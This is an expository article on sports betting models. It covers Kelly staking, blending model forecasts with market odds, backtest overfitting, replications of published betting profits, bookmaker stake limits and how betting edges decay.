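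The same thing happens when the errors are random. Suppose both sides have a true chance of 0.50 in every match, the market prices them correctly, and the model's forecasts scatter around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At odds of 1.923 on either side, the bettor sees a profitable bet in about 69% of matches. The model's average probability on those bets is 0.553, which implies a return of 6.4%. The real return is −3.8%. The forecasts are right on average over all matches, but the bettor bets only when a forecast is high relative to the odds, and those forecasts are too high on average.

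*JockeyBench* (2026) tested nine language models on horse races. When the models forecast directly, seven of the nine gave their top picks too low a chance of winning. But all nine gave too high a chance to the horses that looked profitable at the odds. One model gave such horses an average chance of 16.78%, and they won 5.21% of the time.

### Kelly staking

A bettor with a real edge still has to decide how much to stake. Let p be the chance of winning, O the decimal odds and f the fraction of his money that he bets. A win multiplies his money by 1 + f(O − 1), and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because results multiply, the average logarithm of these factors determines how fast his money grows in the long run:

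growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f(O − 1)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where the slope of this expression is zero:

p(O − 1) / (1 + f(O − 1)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the rule that John Kelly published in 1956:

f = (pO − 1) / (O − 1)

The Kelly stake, as a share of the bettor's money, is the edge divided by the profit on a winning bet of one unit. At odds of 2.00 and a true chance of 0.52, the edge is 4% and the profit is one unit, so the stake is 4%.

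A model that gives the same side a 0.60 chance leads the bettor to stake 20% of his money. The bet still has an edge of 4%, but the stake is ruinous. One win and one loss leave him with 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of what he had. The table shows what happens to his money over 100 such bets with the expected 52 wins and 48 losses.

| Stake, as a share of his money | Change after 100 bets |
|---|---|
| 2% (half the correct Kelly stake) | +6% |
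| 4% (the correct Kelly stake) | +8% |
| 8% (twice the correct stake) | 0% |
| 20% (the model's stake) | −71% |

Staking half the correct Kelly amount keeps about three-quarters of the growth, while staking twice that amount loses all of it. A bettor who is unsure of his edge should therefore stake less than the Kelly formula suggests, and many stake half as much.

### The growth formula

The same reasoning connects a bettor's money to his forecasting score. Take a market without a margin, in which outcome i has a true probability rᵢ and a market probability mᵢ, so that its odds are 1/mᵢ. A Kelly bettor with forecasts tᵢ divides all his money among the outcomes in those proportions. (With two outcomes, this is the same as the single bet above. Putting 52% on one side and 48% on the other at odds of 2.00 leaves him with 104% or 96% of his money.) If outcome i happens, his money is multiplied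 by tᵢ/mᵢ, so

growth = Σ rᵢ × ln(tᵢ/mᵢ)

Dividing both probabilities inside the logarithm by rᵢ splits this into two sums:

growth = Σ rᵢ × ln(rᵢ/mᵢ) − Σ rᵢ × ln(rᵢ/tᵢ)

The first sum is the market's distance from the truth and the second is the model's. This distance, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is how much higher a forecaster's expected log loss is than that of a perfect forecast. A full Kelly bettor's money grows only if his model has a lower log loss than the market.

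The formula also works on actual results, even when the true probabilities are unknown. In Pitcan's test on Serie A, the goals model's log loss was 0.0238 higher than that of the closing odds. A bettor who followed the model, staking the full Kelly amount on each match in turn at margin-free odds, would have seen the logarithm of his money fall by an average of 0.0238 per match, halving his money about every 29 matches.

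Hubáček and Šír point out that a full Kelly bettor therefore gains nothing from making different errors from the market. In their example, each side has a true 0.50 chance of winning. The market puts the home side's chance at 0.30 and the model puts it at 0.70. Both are equally far from the truth, so the Kelly bettor's money doesn't grow. Yet a modest bet on the home side at odds of 3.33 has an expected profit of 67% of the stake. The Kelly bettor wastes this edge by staking far too much.

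### Why a fraction of Kelly works better

Suppose the bettor stakes only a share λ of the Kelly amounts and keeps the rest in his pocket. If outcome i happens, his money is multiplied by

(1 − λ) + λ × tᵢ/mᵢ = (λtᵢ + (1 − λ)mᵢ) / mᵢ

That is what a full Kelly bettor would get with a forecast of λtᵢ + (1 − λ)mᵢ, a weighted average of the model and the market. Halving the stakes is the same as giving the model and the price equal weight. In Hubáček and Šír's example, the average of 0.70 and 0.30 equals the true chance, 0.50, so half Kelly is the best possible stake and the bettor's money grows by about 9% per match.

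The same correction protects the bettor in the even and underrated matches. With full Kelly, he bets 21% of his money on each home side in the even matches, where he has no edge, and only 17% in the underrated ones. The table shows what €1,000 typically becomes after 50 matches of each kind, at the 4% margin.

| Staking | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Full Kelly | €450 |
| Half Kelly | €1,030 |
| Quarter Kelly | €1,125 |
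| €10 on every match | €1,060 |

Fractional staking can't help a model that has nothing to add. Pitcan's goals model had a pooling weight of zero, which implies that even a small fraction of the Kelly stake would have lost money. (Pitcan's blend multiplies probabilities and this one averages them, but for small weights that makes little difference.)

Galekwa and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Matej and colleagues tested staking methods on horse racing, basketball and football. The formal strategies needed such modifications to control risk, and an adaptive version of fractional Kelly did especially well. Beggy (2023), a student paper, reports that full Kelly staking led to bankruptcy in every scenario, while half Kelly, limited to bets with an apparent edge above a threshold, would have earned about 80% a year. The bankruptcies fit the theory, but the 80% is much less reliable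 because it describes bets on the same matches that make up the dataset. In Grady and colleagues' simulated football season, AI agents also allowed too little for errors in their own estimates, and several went broke.

### Benter's racing system

Bill Benter, an American gambler, combined all these ideas in a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races. By the summer of 1986, the end of their first season, Benter and his partner Alan Woods had lost $120,000. But in a 1994 paper, Benter reported significant profits over five years of real betting.

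The first part was a model built from what Benter called fundamental variables, such as a horse's past performances. It gives each horse a score Vᵢ, which is a weighted sum of its characteristics, and converts the scores into probabilities:

fᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ)

The sum covers all the horses in the race. Statisticians call this model a multinomial logit. *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, published in 1986, had applied the same kind of model to 200 races, using characteristics of the horses and jockeys.

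Benter's second step was to blend these probabilities with the public's. Bets at Hong Kong's racetracks go into a pool, and the share of it bet on a horse gives the public's probability πᵢ. The blended probability is

cᵢ = fᵢ^α × πᵢ^β / Σ fⱼ^α × πⱼ^β

A second logit estimates the weights α and β from past races. Unlike the two weights in Pitcan's blend, they don't have to add up to one, so the blend can also correct for a public that is too cautious or too bold. These races should be different from the ones used to fit the fundamental model. Otherwise the model looks better than it is and the estimate of α is too large.

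In an invented race with three horses, the public gives them win probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the fundamental model gives them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. If the track keeps 20% of the pool, a winning bet on the second horse pays 0.80/0.30, or 2.67 times the stake. Using the fundamental model alone, the expected profit on that bet is 6.7%. If α and β are both 0.5, the horse's blended probability is 0.349 and the bet loses 7.0% on average. The blend therefore rejects many bets that look profitable only because the model disagrees with the crowd.

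According to Grady and colleagues, Benter bet only a fraction of the amount Kelly's rule recommended, to allow for errors in his estimates, and he limited his stakes because his own money moved the odds.

The second limit matters a lot in a pool. Suppose bettors have staked $1 million on a race, $100,000 of it on a horse with a true chance of 0.14, and the track keeps 20%. The horse pays $8 per dollar bet, which gives an expected profit of 12%. A $10,000 bet lowers the pay-out to $7.35 and the expected profit to 2.8%. A $20,000 bet instead has an expected loss of 4.8%.

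Benter's profits are strong evidence that a model with information the public lacks can make money, because they came from real bets over several years. They are weaker evidence that such a model could make money against today's closing odds on football or basketball, because Benter bet against a pool of other customers' money, with no professional bookmaker setting the price.

### Training a model to disagree

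Most forecasters try to make their models as accurate as possible and then look for bets. *Exploiting sports-betting market using machine learning* (Hubáček, Šourek and Železný, 2019) instead proposes training the model to be both accurate and less correlated with the bookmaker's odds.

Later work by Hubáček makes their reasons clearer. In *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization* (2024), he rebuilt nine published football models and found that their forecasts were very similar. His own model was clearly more accurate than those nine but still much less accurate than the bookmakers. A bettor who can't predict more accurately than the bookmakers might do better with a model whose errors differ from theirs.

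Hubáček and Šír simulated bets in which the true probabilities were known and the bookmaker charged no margin. They compared models that picked about 70% of winners and differed only in how strongly their forecasts correlated with the bookmaker's. With equal stakes, a model with a correlation of 0.85 earned 3.1%, while an equally accurate model with a correlation of 0.95 lost 5.5%.

They attribute the opportunity to the "market taker's advantage". A bookmaker has to price every match, while a bettor chooses his bets and needs to know only the direction of the bookmaker's error. As an illustration, they treat the true chance, the price and the model's forecast as three independent random numbers. Neither the bookmaker nor the model has any skill, but the bettor still backs the right side two times in three, because when the price is too low, a random forecast is more likely to fall above it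 than below.

Real prices are far more accurate than random ones, though. Hubáček and Šír's more general argument also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, that prices scatter evenly around the truth, so that sides with a true chance of 0.60 have an average price of 0.60. This is different from calibration, which requires that sides priced at 0.60 win 60% of the time.

Suppose true chances are either 0.40 or 0.60 and each price is 0.10 too high or too low, at random. Every side priced at 0.70 then has a true chance of 0.60, so anyone could profit without a model by betting against it. With real closing odds, by contrast, favourites tend to win slightly more often than the rescaled odds imply.

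If prices are calibrated and a model contains no information beyond them, betting on its disagreements with the market loses the margin on average. A model can be much less accurate than the price and still make money, but it has to contain information that the price lacks. Hubáček and Šír prove that a model is most profitable when its errors are always in the opposite direction to the market's. Such a model is very informative, because if the two errors are the same size, averaging the two forecasts gives the true probability.

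To train such a model in practice, Hubáček and Šír minimised

(t − result)² − γ × (t − m)²

where t is the model's probability, m is the market's, and γ sets how strongly the training rewards disagreement. If r is the best estimate that the model's inputs allow and the market's price is one of those inputs, the lowest expected value is at

t = (r − γm) / (1 − γ)

If the model's best estimate is 0.55, the price is 0.50 and γ is 0.4, the trained forecast is 0.583, which exaggerates the disagreement but stays on the same side of the price. So for an ideal model that sees the odds, this training changes the size of the apparent edge but not which team the bettor backs. It can improve the choice of teams only because real models can't fit every match well and may do better by concentrating on those where they differ from the bookmaker.

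The test on real games used player statistics from American professional basketball and covered 9,093 games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons. For each season, Hubáček and Šír trained a neural network only on earlier seasons. They tried equal stakes and a portfolio method, which divides the money among the available bets to get the highest ratio of expected profit to risk. The table shows the average profit of the models that did not have the odds as an input. The bookmakers picked about 69% of winners.

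| γ | Winners picked | Profit, equal stakes | Profit, portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

With equal stakes, rewarding disagreement with the market reduced the loss from more than the bookmakers' margins (about 2.5% to 4.5%) to almost nothing. Models that had the odds as an input also improved. But equal stakes still lost money at every setting, even though the theory had been developed mainly for equal stakes.

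The portfolio's 1.7% profit is hard to distinguish from luck. Hubáček and Šír give a standard error of 0.14 points, but that measures the variation between ten training runs on the same games. With at most one bet per game, luck in the game results alone would move the average return on even-money bets by about one percentage point. They also report returns for every value of γ on the same seasons they bet on, so choosing the best value relies on hindsight. The method probably recovered part of the margin in the one league tested, but it's much less certain that it would have made a profit.

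### Choosing a model by accuracy or calibration

Bettors often have to choose among several models. Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine learning for sports betting*, trained models on several seasons of a basketball league and simulated bets on one further season at published odds. Choosing models by calibration returned +34.69% on average, while choosing them by accuracy returned −35.17%. The best results were +36.93% and +5.56%, respectively.

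Two models that pick the same winners are equally accurate, but they can lead to different bets. Suppose that, for a group of teams that win 60% of the time, one model gives a probability of 0.60 and the other gives 0.70. If the odds imply 0.65, a bettor who follows the overconfident model would back those teams and lose an average of 7.7% per bet, while one who follows the calibrated model would not back them.

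The size of the returns is much less believable, given the 1% to 3% that the betting firm StarLizard reportedly aims for. An earlier version of *Machine learning for sports betting* reported average returns of 110.42% for models chosen by calibration and 2.98% for models chosen by accuracy, with best returns of 902.01% and 222.84%. Calibration came out ahead in both versions, but the returns changed too much between them to show what a bettor should expect. Walsh and Joshi also published a corrigendum to the journal article in March 2025. Galekwa and colleagues' review cites the result as returns "69.86% higher", but that figure is the gap in percentage points between the journal article's two averages.

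One season of one league is also a narrow basis for a general rule, and choosing a model by calibration alone can select a useless one. For example, a forecaster who only quotes base rates can be well calibrated, but would find a large edge whenever a weak home side had long odds. Bettors lose the most to the favourite-longshot bias on those bets. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the agent with the best calibration on its top picks had the worst Brier score of the four.

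Log loss is a safer criterion than accuracy or calibration alone, because it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. For a bettor, the growth formula suggests blending each model with the odds and choosing the model whose blend has the lowest log loss on new matches. If no blend has a lower log loss than the odds alone, none of the models is worth betting on, however accurate or well calibrated it is.

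## Do reported betting profits survive replication and real betting?

Most reported betting profits come from backtests, which simulate a strategy on past matches and odds. Researchers have checked two of these profits in unusual detail. In tennis, a 28.8% return depended on one wrong number in the data. In football, a smaller profit was probably real, but it ended when bookmakers cut the bettors' stakes to a few dollars.

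### How a backtest flatters a strategy

A backtest can use odds that a bettor could not realistically have taken. Comparison websites list the prices of dozens of bookmakers, and many studies assume that the bettor always gets the highest price. Ramirez, Reade and Singleton (2022), in *Betting on a buzz*, collected odds on women's tennis from 40 to 60 bookmakers per match. In 2019 and early 2020, the margin was 5.3% at the average odds and −0.2% at the best odds. A negative margin means that a bettor could guarantee a profit by backing both players. A simulation at the best odds starts from about break-even, while one at average odds starts about 5% behind. Ramirez and colleagues call the best odds "not normally realistic", because running dozens of accounts takes time and money, and some bookmakers don't accept customers from every country.

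Errors in the recorded odds are a bigger problem because they don't cancel out. The simulated bettor skips bets whose odds are recorded too low and takes those whose odds are recorded too high, because they look like bargains. Under Kelly staking, he also bets heavily on them.

Leakage happens when a model receives information from after the bet is placed. Ramirez and colleagues' model was at risk of this because it used the number of visits to players' Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia counts visits by the day in universal time, and the match data gave only the local date, so visits on the day of a match could include people looking up the winner. The researchers therefore used visits from the day before.

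Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many strategies and reporting the best. Suppose someone tests twenty worthless betting rules, each on a different set of 1,000 evenly balanced matches, at odds of 1.923. The bookmaker's margin makes these bets lose 3.8% on average, yet the best of the twenty rules will typically show a profit of nearly 2%.

*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) shows this with simulated prices that move at random, so no trading rule has an expected profit. The rule that did best over the first 400 days had an annual Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by its variability) of 1.62, which would be good for a real fund, but its expected profit afterwards was still zero.

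Researchers can overfit a backtest without meaning to. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) describes an investment team whose strategy disappoints in a backtest. Because the team believes in the idea, it tries to improve one component after another until the result is acceptable. Each change may only fit the strategy more closely to chance patterns in the old data.

Some common checks for overfitting don't help. *Beating the House* (2019), a study of several sports, tuned two betting thresholds on its sample, then used a bootstrap, which redraws the bets at random many times, to argue that the profit did not come from overfitting. But every redrawn sample comes from the bets used to tune the thresholds, so the bootstrap can't rule out that the thresholds were fitted to luck. A test on new matches would have been more convincing.

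### How many bets a test needs

Even a flawless backtest needs a lot of bets. Suppose a bettor wins 51% of his bets at odds of 2.00, an edge of 2%. Each bet gains or loses one unit, so the standard deviation of a single result is almost exactly 1, and the standard error of the average return over n bets is 1/√n. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors above zero. An average return of 2% reaches it when

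n = (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 9,600

A bettor with a true edge of 2% still has only an even chance of passing the test after 9,600 bets, because his luck will be below average half the time. To have an 80% chance, his expected return must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero, since 80% of results fall no more than 0.84 standard errors below the average. This requires

n = (2.80 / 0.02)² = 19,600

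A Premier League season has 380 matches. The table assumes one bet on every match, at odds of 2.00. That number of bets is generous, because few strategies would bet on every match.

| True edge | Bets for an even chance of detection | Bets for an 80% chance | Seasons for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38,400 | 78,400 | 206 |
| 2% | 9,600 | 19,600 | 52 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 3,100 | 8 |
| 10% | 380 | 780 | 2 |

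Results vary more at long odds. At odds of 5.00, the standard deviation of a bet's return is about twice the stake, so detecting a given edge takes about four times as many bets as at even odds. A researcher who studies one league for a few seasons can detect only very large edges, and a large apparent edge in a betting market is probably an error.

### The Wikipedia "buzz" study

Ramirez and colleagues asked whether public interest in a tennis player reveals something that bookmakers miss. They collected 10,522 women's matches played between January 2015 and February 2020. For each player, they compared visits to her English Wikipedia page on the day before the match with her median daily visits over the previous year:

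buzz = ln(player's visits / her usual visits) − ln(opponent's visits / opponent's usual visits)

If a player who usually gets 100 visits a day gets 400, and her opponent's visits are normal, her buzz is ln 4, or 1.39.

Ramirez and colleagues then ran a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression on the matches from 2015 to 2018, with the odds, the players' rankings and buzz as inputs. Players with high buzz tended to lose, but less often than their odds implied. Each extra unit of buzz went with a chance of winning 0.9 percentage points higher than the odds implied, so the player in the example was about 1.2 points more likely to win than her odds suggested. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it grew when they left out tournaments in the easternmost time zones, where Wikipedia's count for the previous day ends closest to the start of play.

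An effect of 1.2 points is small compared with a margin of more than 5%. By a rough calculation from the fitted equation, a player in an even match at average odds would need her visits to rise more than twentyfold relative to her opponent's before a bet on her looked profitable.

Ramirez and colleagues then simulated bets on 2,595 later matches, from 2019 and early 2020, using the Kelly formula to size each stake from a fixed budget per bet. At average odds, they found 221 bets, which lost 6.4%. At the odds of Bet365, the largest online bookmaker, the same forecasts earned 17.3% and a version without the rankings earned 28.8%, while bets based on Elo ratings lost about 12%.

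The difference between the first two results is odd, because Bet365's margin was higher than the average bookmaker's (6.5% against 5.3%). The method helps explain it, because the forecasts came from the average odds while the bets were at Bet365's odds. A bet could therefore look attractive simply because Bet365's recorded price was far above other bookmakers' prices, even if that record was wrong.

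Clegg and Cartlidge (2023) repeated the study in *Not feeling the buzz* and found such a price. The data listed Bet365's odds on Polona Hercog in one match as 5.50, when the best price elsewhere was 2.10. The simulated bettor staked 39.3% of his budget on her, compared with an average of less than 2% per bet. Under the Kelly formula, that stake implies that the model gave her about a 50% chance, roughly the same as other bookmakers did, so buzz had little to do with the bet.

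Hercog won, and the bet earned 0.393 × 4.50, or about 1.8 times the budget for a single bet. The 28.8% strategy's total profit was 1.4 times that budget, so its other bets lost money overall.

| Strategy at Bet365's odds | Original return | Return without the Hercog bet |
|---|---|---|
| Buzz and rankings | 17.3% | −7.4% |
| Buzz without rankings | 28.8% | −6.3% |
| Buzz without rankings, close matches only | 29.4% | 12.4% |

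The third strategy was limited to players whose odds implied a 40% to 60% chance of winning. It kept a profit of 12.4% on its remaining 262 bets. With equal stakes, the standard error on that many even-money bets would be about 6%, and Kelly stakes make it larger. The strategy was also the best of eight variants based on buzz. When Clegg and Cartlidge extended the data to August 2023, it earned no further profit.

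They found at least one other bad price, odds of 127 recorded against 1.24, which may have been 1.27 with the decimal point missing. Ramirez and colleagues had made their code public, which makes such checks much easier. The effect of buzz on forecast errors may still be real, since a wrong price at one bookmaker hardly changes an average of 40 or more bookmakers' prices. But there is no good evidence that anyone could have made money from it.

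Corrections don't always reach later readers. The systematic review by Galekwa and colleagues cites the original study and its correction as two examples of using machine learning to find mispriced odds.

### Other tests in tennis

A return of 28.8% was far above the 3.56%, 3.8% and 4.35% that Clegg and Cartlidge quote from earlier tennis studies. The 4.35% figure comes from Sipko's *Machine Learning for the Prediction of Professional Tennis Matches* (2015), a student project at Imperial College London that trained models on players' past performances.

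Returns of this size are more believable, but they are hard to confirm. At even-money odds, a 4% return becomes statistically significant after about 2,400 bets, and a bettor with a true 4% edge needs about 4,900 for an 80% chance of a significant result. According to Ramirez and colleagues, published tennis models cannot normally beat bookmakers unless the bettor shops around for the best odds. Part of a 4% return may therefore come from choosing the bookmaker rather than from the forecasting model.

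Wilkens (2021), in *Sports prediction and betting models in the machine learning age*, ran one of the largest tests, applying many machine-learning methods to men's and women's tennis matches. None averaged much above 70% accuracy. The odds already contained most of the useful information, and adding data on the players and matches did not significantly improve the predictions. For most models and staking methods, betting returns were volatile and mostly negative over the longer term, whether the bets were on favourites or outsiders. Combining several models was the most promising approach.

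This negative result is stronger evidence than a single positive one. Trying many models and staking methods makes a lucky profit more likely, yet Wilkens still found mostly losses.

### Betting on out-of-line odds with real money

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, deliberately looked for out-of-line prices like the one the tennis strategy picked out by accident. They treated the average of many bookmakers' odds as the best available forecast of football results, rather than trying to improve on it, and bet when one firm's price was much better than that average.

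They started with the closing odds of up to 32 bookmakers for 479,440 matches in 818 leagues, played between 2005 and 2015. Let p be one divided by the average odds. Actual frequencies followed p almost exactly once they subtracted a constant for the margin, which was 0.034 for home wins, 0.057 for draws and 0.037 for away wins. Their rule was to back an outcome if

best odds > 1 / (p − 0.05)

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, p is 0.50 and the rule requires odds above 2.22. The home side's chance is about 0.50 − 0.034 = 0.466, so a bet at 2.22 has an edge of 3.6%. The rule is much stricter for outsiders. When the average odds are 10, some bookmaker must offer more than 20. As a result, the bets had average odds of only 2.30, and just 2% were on draws.

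Kaunitz and colleagues tested the rule in four stages, each closer to real betting.

| Test | Period | Bets | Bets won | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation at closing odds | 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 44.4% | 3.5% |
| Simulation at odds 1 to 5 hours before kick-off | September 2015 – February 2016 | 6,994 | 47.6% | 9.9% |
| Paper trading | March – April 2016 | 407 | 44.5% | 5.5% |
| Real money | April – September 2016 | 265 | 47.2% | 8.5% |

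Luck can't explain the ten-year result. The standard error on that many bets is about half a percentage point, and random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. Kaunitz and colleagues chose the rule's 0.05 value after trying values from 0.01 to 0.10 on the same matches, but such a small search could account for only a fraction of the profit. The second simulation used new matches and did even better.

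The ten-year simulation suggests that the out-of-line bookmakers were partly right, though. The average odds implied that 45.9% of the bets would win, but only 44.4% did. Over 56,435 bets, that gap is about seven standard errors, although Kaunitz and colleagues regard the two figures as close. At odds of 2.30, the gap cut the strategy's return by more than three percentage points, about half the return that the average odds implied. The random bets had no such gap. A bookmaker with an unusually high price sometimes knows something that the others don't, or has reacted sooner to news.

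A bettor might also be unable to get these prices. In the paper-trading stage, Kaunitz and colleagues checked each price on the bookmaker's website and recorded the bet without placing it. About 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed. They reran the simulation with a random 30% of matches removed, and it was still profitable. But the lost prices were probably not random, because a bookmaker has most reason to correct the prices furthest from those of other bookmakers.

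Then they placed 265 bets with real money, usually $50 each, and made $957.50 in five months. They report a return of 8.5%. A flat $50 per bet would make it 7.2%, so some stakes may have been smaller. The standard error of the return at these odds is about 7 percentage points, so the real-money profit alone is weak evidence of an edge. The paper bets and real bets together returned 6.2%, and random betting would have done as well about 1 time in 11.

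They also missed most of the opportunities because nobody was available to place bets around the clock. The simulation had about ten times as many bets over a similar period. The profit was less than $200 a month, and one helper did most of the work of placing bets and dealing with bookmakers.

Within a few months, the bookmakers began to restrict the accounts. They sometimes inspected bets by hand, and in most of those cases they refused the bet or offered a lower stake. William Hill allowed about $24 on one bet, Interwetten $11.11, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25. Kaunitz and colleagues stopped betting, partly because the limits were unlikely to be random, so the simulations were a poor guide to returns on the bets they could still place. They want governments to either ban such limits or make bookmakers disclose them.

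Bookmakers can't identify a winning customer from his profits over a few hundred bets, so they probably reacted to the prices he took.

The four stages together are good evidence that the edge existed, mainly because of the two simulations, but they don't show that anyone could have earned much from it. The strategy also didn't forecast better than the market, since its forecast was the average market price. The profit came from differences in odds between bookmakers, some of which raise their odds to attract customers.

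### Professional betting firms

A few bettors, including Benter, have made a living from their forecasts for years. Today's professional betting firms don't publish their bets, so the public evidence comes from journalists, company accounts and lawsuits.

StarLizard, Tony Bloom's firm, is the best known. The Journal, an Irish news site, describes it as a consultancy whose statistical models produce more accurate football odds than bookmakers offer. The firm also places hundreds of millions of pounds in bets a year for wealthy clients, and most of the money comes from Bloom.

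A former employee, Ryan Dudfield, has since alleged a much larger figure in a lawsuit against Bloom, who is also chairman of the football club Brighton and Hove Albion (Massey, 2025, *Albion chairman sued over ‘£600m gambling syndicate’*). According to Racing Post's *High Court case alleges Tony Bloom's betting empire makes £600m a year*, Dudfield claims $17.5 million as a share of the syndicate's profits. His court documents allege that it wins about £600 million a year and bets through other people's accounts.

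The figures are inconsistent if "winnings" means profit. At the 1% to 3% return StarLizard reportedly aims for, a £600 million profit would require betting £20 billion to £60 billion a year. Either the £600 million includes stakes returned on winning bets, or one of the other figures is wrong or out of date.

Smartodds, which Matthew Benham controls, sells research and analysis on sporting events. The company-data site Endole lists a turnover of £16.64 million and 105 employees for the year to March 2025. Its customers evidently think the analysis is worth paying for, but turnover doesn't measure how well their bets perform.

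A firm of this kind can test its own edge much better than an academic can. If it bets on football leagues around the world, it could place 19,600 bets in a year or two, enough for a good chance of detecting a 2% edge. The same test would take 52 seasons using only Premier League matches.

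## How quickly do betting edges disappear?

Odds usually absorb new information within hours or days, and prediction markets often correct inconsistent prices within seconds. A published bias can last for decades, though it rarely stays large enough to be profitable. A bookmaker can also end a customer's edge at any time by lowering their betting limit, even if the odds stay wrong.

### How far odds move before the start

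Point spreads in American football move little in the days before a game. Levitt reports that in the early 2000s the posted spread changed 1.4 times on average in the last five days, usually by half a point. In 90% of games, Tuesday's spread was within one point of the spread at kickoff.

A game's final point difference typically lands about 13.3 points from the spread, so a spread that is one point better raises the chance of winning a bet by only about 3 percentage points. A bettor who always beat the closing spread by one point would win about 53% of bets, barely more than the 52.4% needed to break even.

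Prices on basketball games move more. In Angelini and De Angelis's data from Kalshi, the average squared error of the price fell by 0.005 over the last day. If the closing price contains all the information in the earlier one, that drop equals the average squared distance between the two prices, so the typical move is √0.005, or about 7 cents on a one-dollar contract. Someone who knew the closing price a day ahead could often pay 50 cents for a contract worth 57, an edge of 14% before fees.

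Some of the movement in odds is noise. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* found that baseball odds tend to overreact, so a move in one direction is more often followed by a move back, and that simple betting rules would have made significant profits. Bouchard (2019), a Harvard thesis on more than 88,000 baseball games from 1977 to 2018, found that odds were less accurate in games where they had moved further between opening and close. Bouchard also suspects overreaction, though games with late news, such as a change of pitcher, may be harder to forecast. A study summarised by Alpha Architect (2015) found similar overreaction in sports betting, but the effect was too small for profits from it to cover the cost of betting.

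### Closing line value

Many bettors judge themselves by closing line value, the percentage by which the odds they took exceed the closing odds. A bet at 2.10 on a team that closes at 2.00 has a closing line value of 5%. They reason that the closing odds are the best available forecast, so a bettor who regularly gets better odds must have known something before the odds reflected it.

Whelan argues in *The Truth about Closing Line Value* that closing line value, which measures how a bet's odds compare with the closing odds, is a poor guide to profit. He collected odds from licensed American sportsbooks on 3,670 professional basketball games over three seasons, at six times from one day to ten minutes before the start. He compared each quote with the median closing odds and sorted them into ten equal groups by closing line value. About half the quotes beat the closing odds, but only the top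 two groups made money. The second-highest group beat the closing odds by 5% on average and earned 0.2%, while the top group earned 11.4%.

The margin explains most of this. Bets in this market lost 4.5% on average, so if the closing odds are right, a bet with closing line value v returns

(1 + v) × (1 − 0.045) − 1

At v = 5% this gives 0.3%, almost exactly what Whelan found. The break-even value is 4.7%. The match is also some evidence that the closing odds on these games were about right.

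Among quotes taken a day before the game, the best tenth earned 16% and the worst tenth lost 25%. The best tenth's profit is much less useful than it looks, because a bettor can't know which tenth a quote belongs to until the odds close. In college basketball, Whelan found that the easiest way to get better odds than the closing odds was to bet early on heavy underdogs, but the closing odds on those teams were so poor that the bets still lost money.

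Closing line value is still a good test of skill, because it is much less noisy than profit. Judging by Whelan's ninth group, the closing line value of a single bet has a standard deviation of roughly 5 percentage points. A bettor whose true average closing line value is 2% would therefore have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result after about 50 bets. Detecting a 2% edge from profits with the same reliability would take 19,600. But he would still lose 2.6% of his stakes at these sportsbooks, and would need a bookmaker that keeps only 2% to break even.

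### Published biases in later seasons

The best-known published bias is in American football, where home underdogs beat the spread 53.3% of the time in Levitt's 21 seasons of data. Levitt cites studies from 1991 and 1997 that had already found an advantage for home teams and underdogs.

The record after that is mixed. *Underdogs are Man's Best Friend* (2004) examined the five seasons ending with the 2003 Super Bowl. Bets on home teams only broke even, but bets on underdogs still did well enough to challenge the idea of an efficient market. Home underdogs then lost heavily in 2005–06. Even so, *Bettor Biases and Market Efficiency*, by Humphreys and colleagues, found that bettors still favoured strong visiting teams from 2005 to 2011. In *Using the Home-Underdog Theory*, Loutsch tested versions of the rule on ten later seasons. Five made money over the whole period, but none did so consistently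 from year to year, and Loutsch concludes that the market is efficient.

That standard is too strict for a betting rule. Only about 70 games a season have a home underdog. If such teams won 53.3% of the time, a bettor backing all of them would still lose money in about 44% of seasons, and the chance of ten profitable seasons in a row would be about 1 in 300. The five profitable versions are weak evidence too, since Loutsch tried several filters. Even if the bias had vanished, a researcher would need about 25 seasons for an 80% chance of telling 50% from 53.3%.

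Finance has a much larger test of how publication affects an edge. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 variables that published studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the period the original studies covered, portfolios built on these variables earned on average 26% less between the end of that period and publication, and 58% less after publication.

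A betting edge is more fragile because it has to cover the bookmaker's margin. Home underdogs won 3.3 percentage points more often than chance, but 2.4 of those points were needed to cover it. If the 3.3-point advantage had shrunk by 26%, the rule would only have broken even. A 58% decline would have cut the winning rate to 51.4%, which loses money, although researchers could still find the bias.

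The edge declined more clearly in ice hockey. Bettors on National Hockey League games once undervalued underdogs enough that backing them was profitable. Over ten further seasons, this bias lasted for the first three and then disappeared. A similar but weaker bias in baseball lasted longer, perhaps because it offered too little profit to attract the bets that would have removed it. *Predictability in Major League Sports* reports that underdogs returned less than favourites in both sports from 2009 to 2025.

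Odds have also become more accurate overall, which removes edges that nobody published. Bouchard found that baseball odds improved mainly between the late 1990s and early 2000s, when information about the sport became better and easier to get.

### Did the edge decay, or was it never there?

A profit that fails to reappear may have been luck or a data error from the start. McLean and Pontiff's division into three periods helps to distinguish these cases from a real edge that disappeared. The table applies it to a hypothetical betting rule that earned 4% in its original data, in a market where the margin costs an ordinary bettor 4%.

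| What happened | Original data | Later matches, before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule fitted luck | +4% | −4% | −4% |
| Bettors competed the edge away | +4% | +4% | −2% |
| Nobody exploited the edge | +4% | +4% | +4% |

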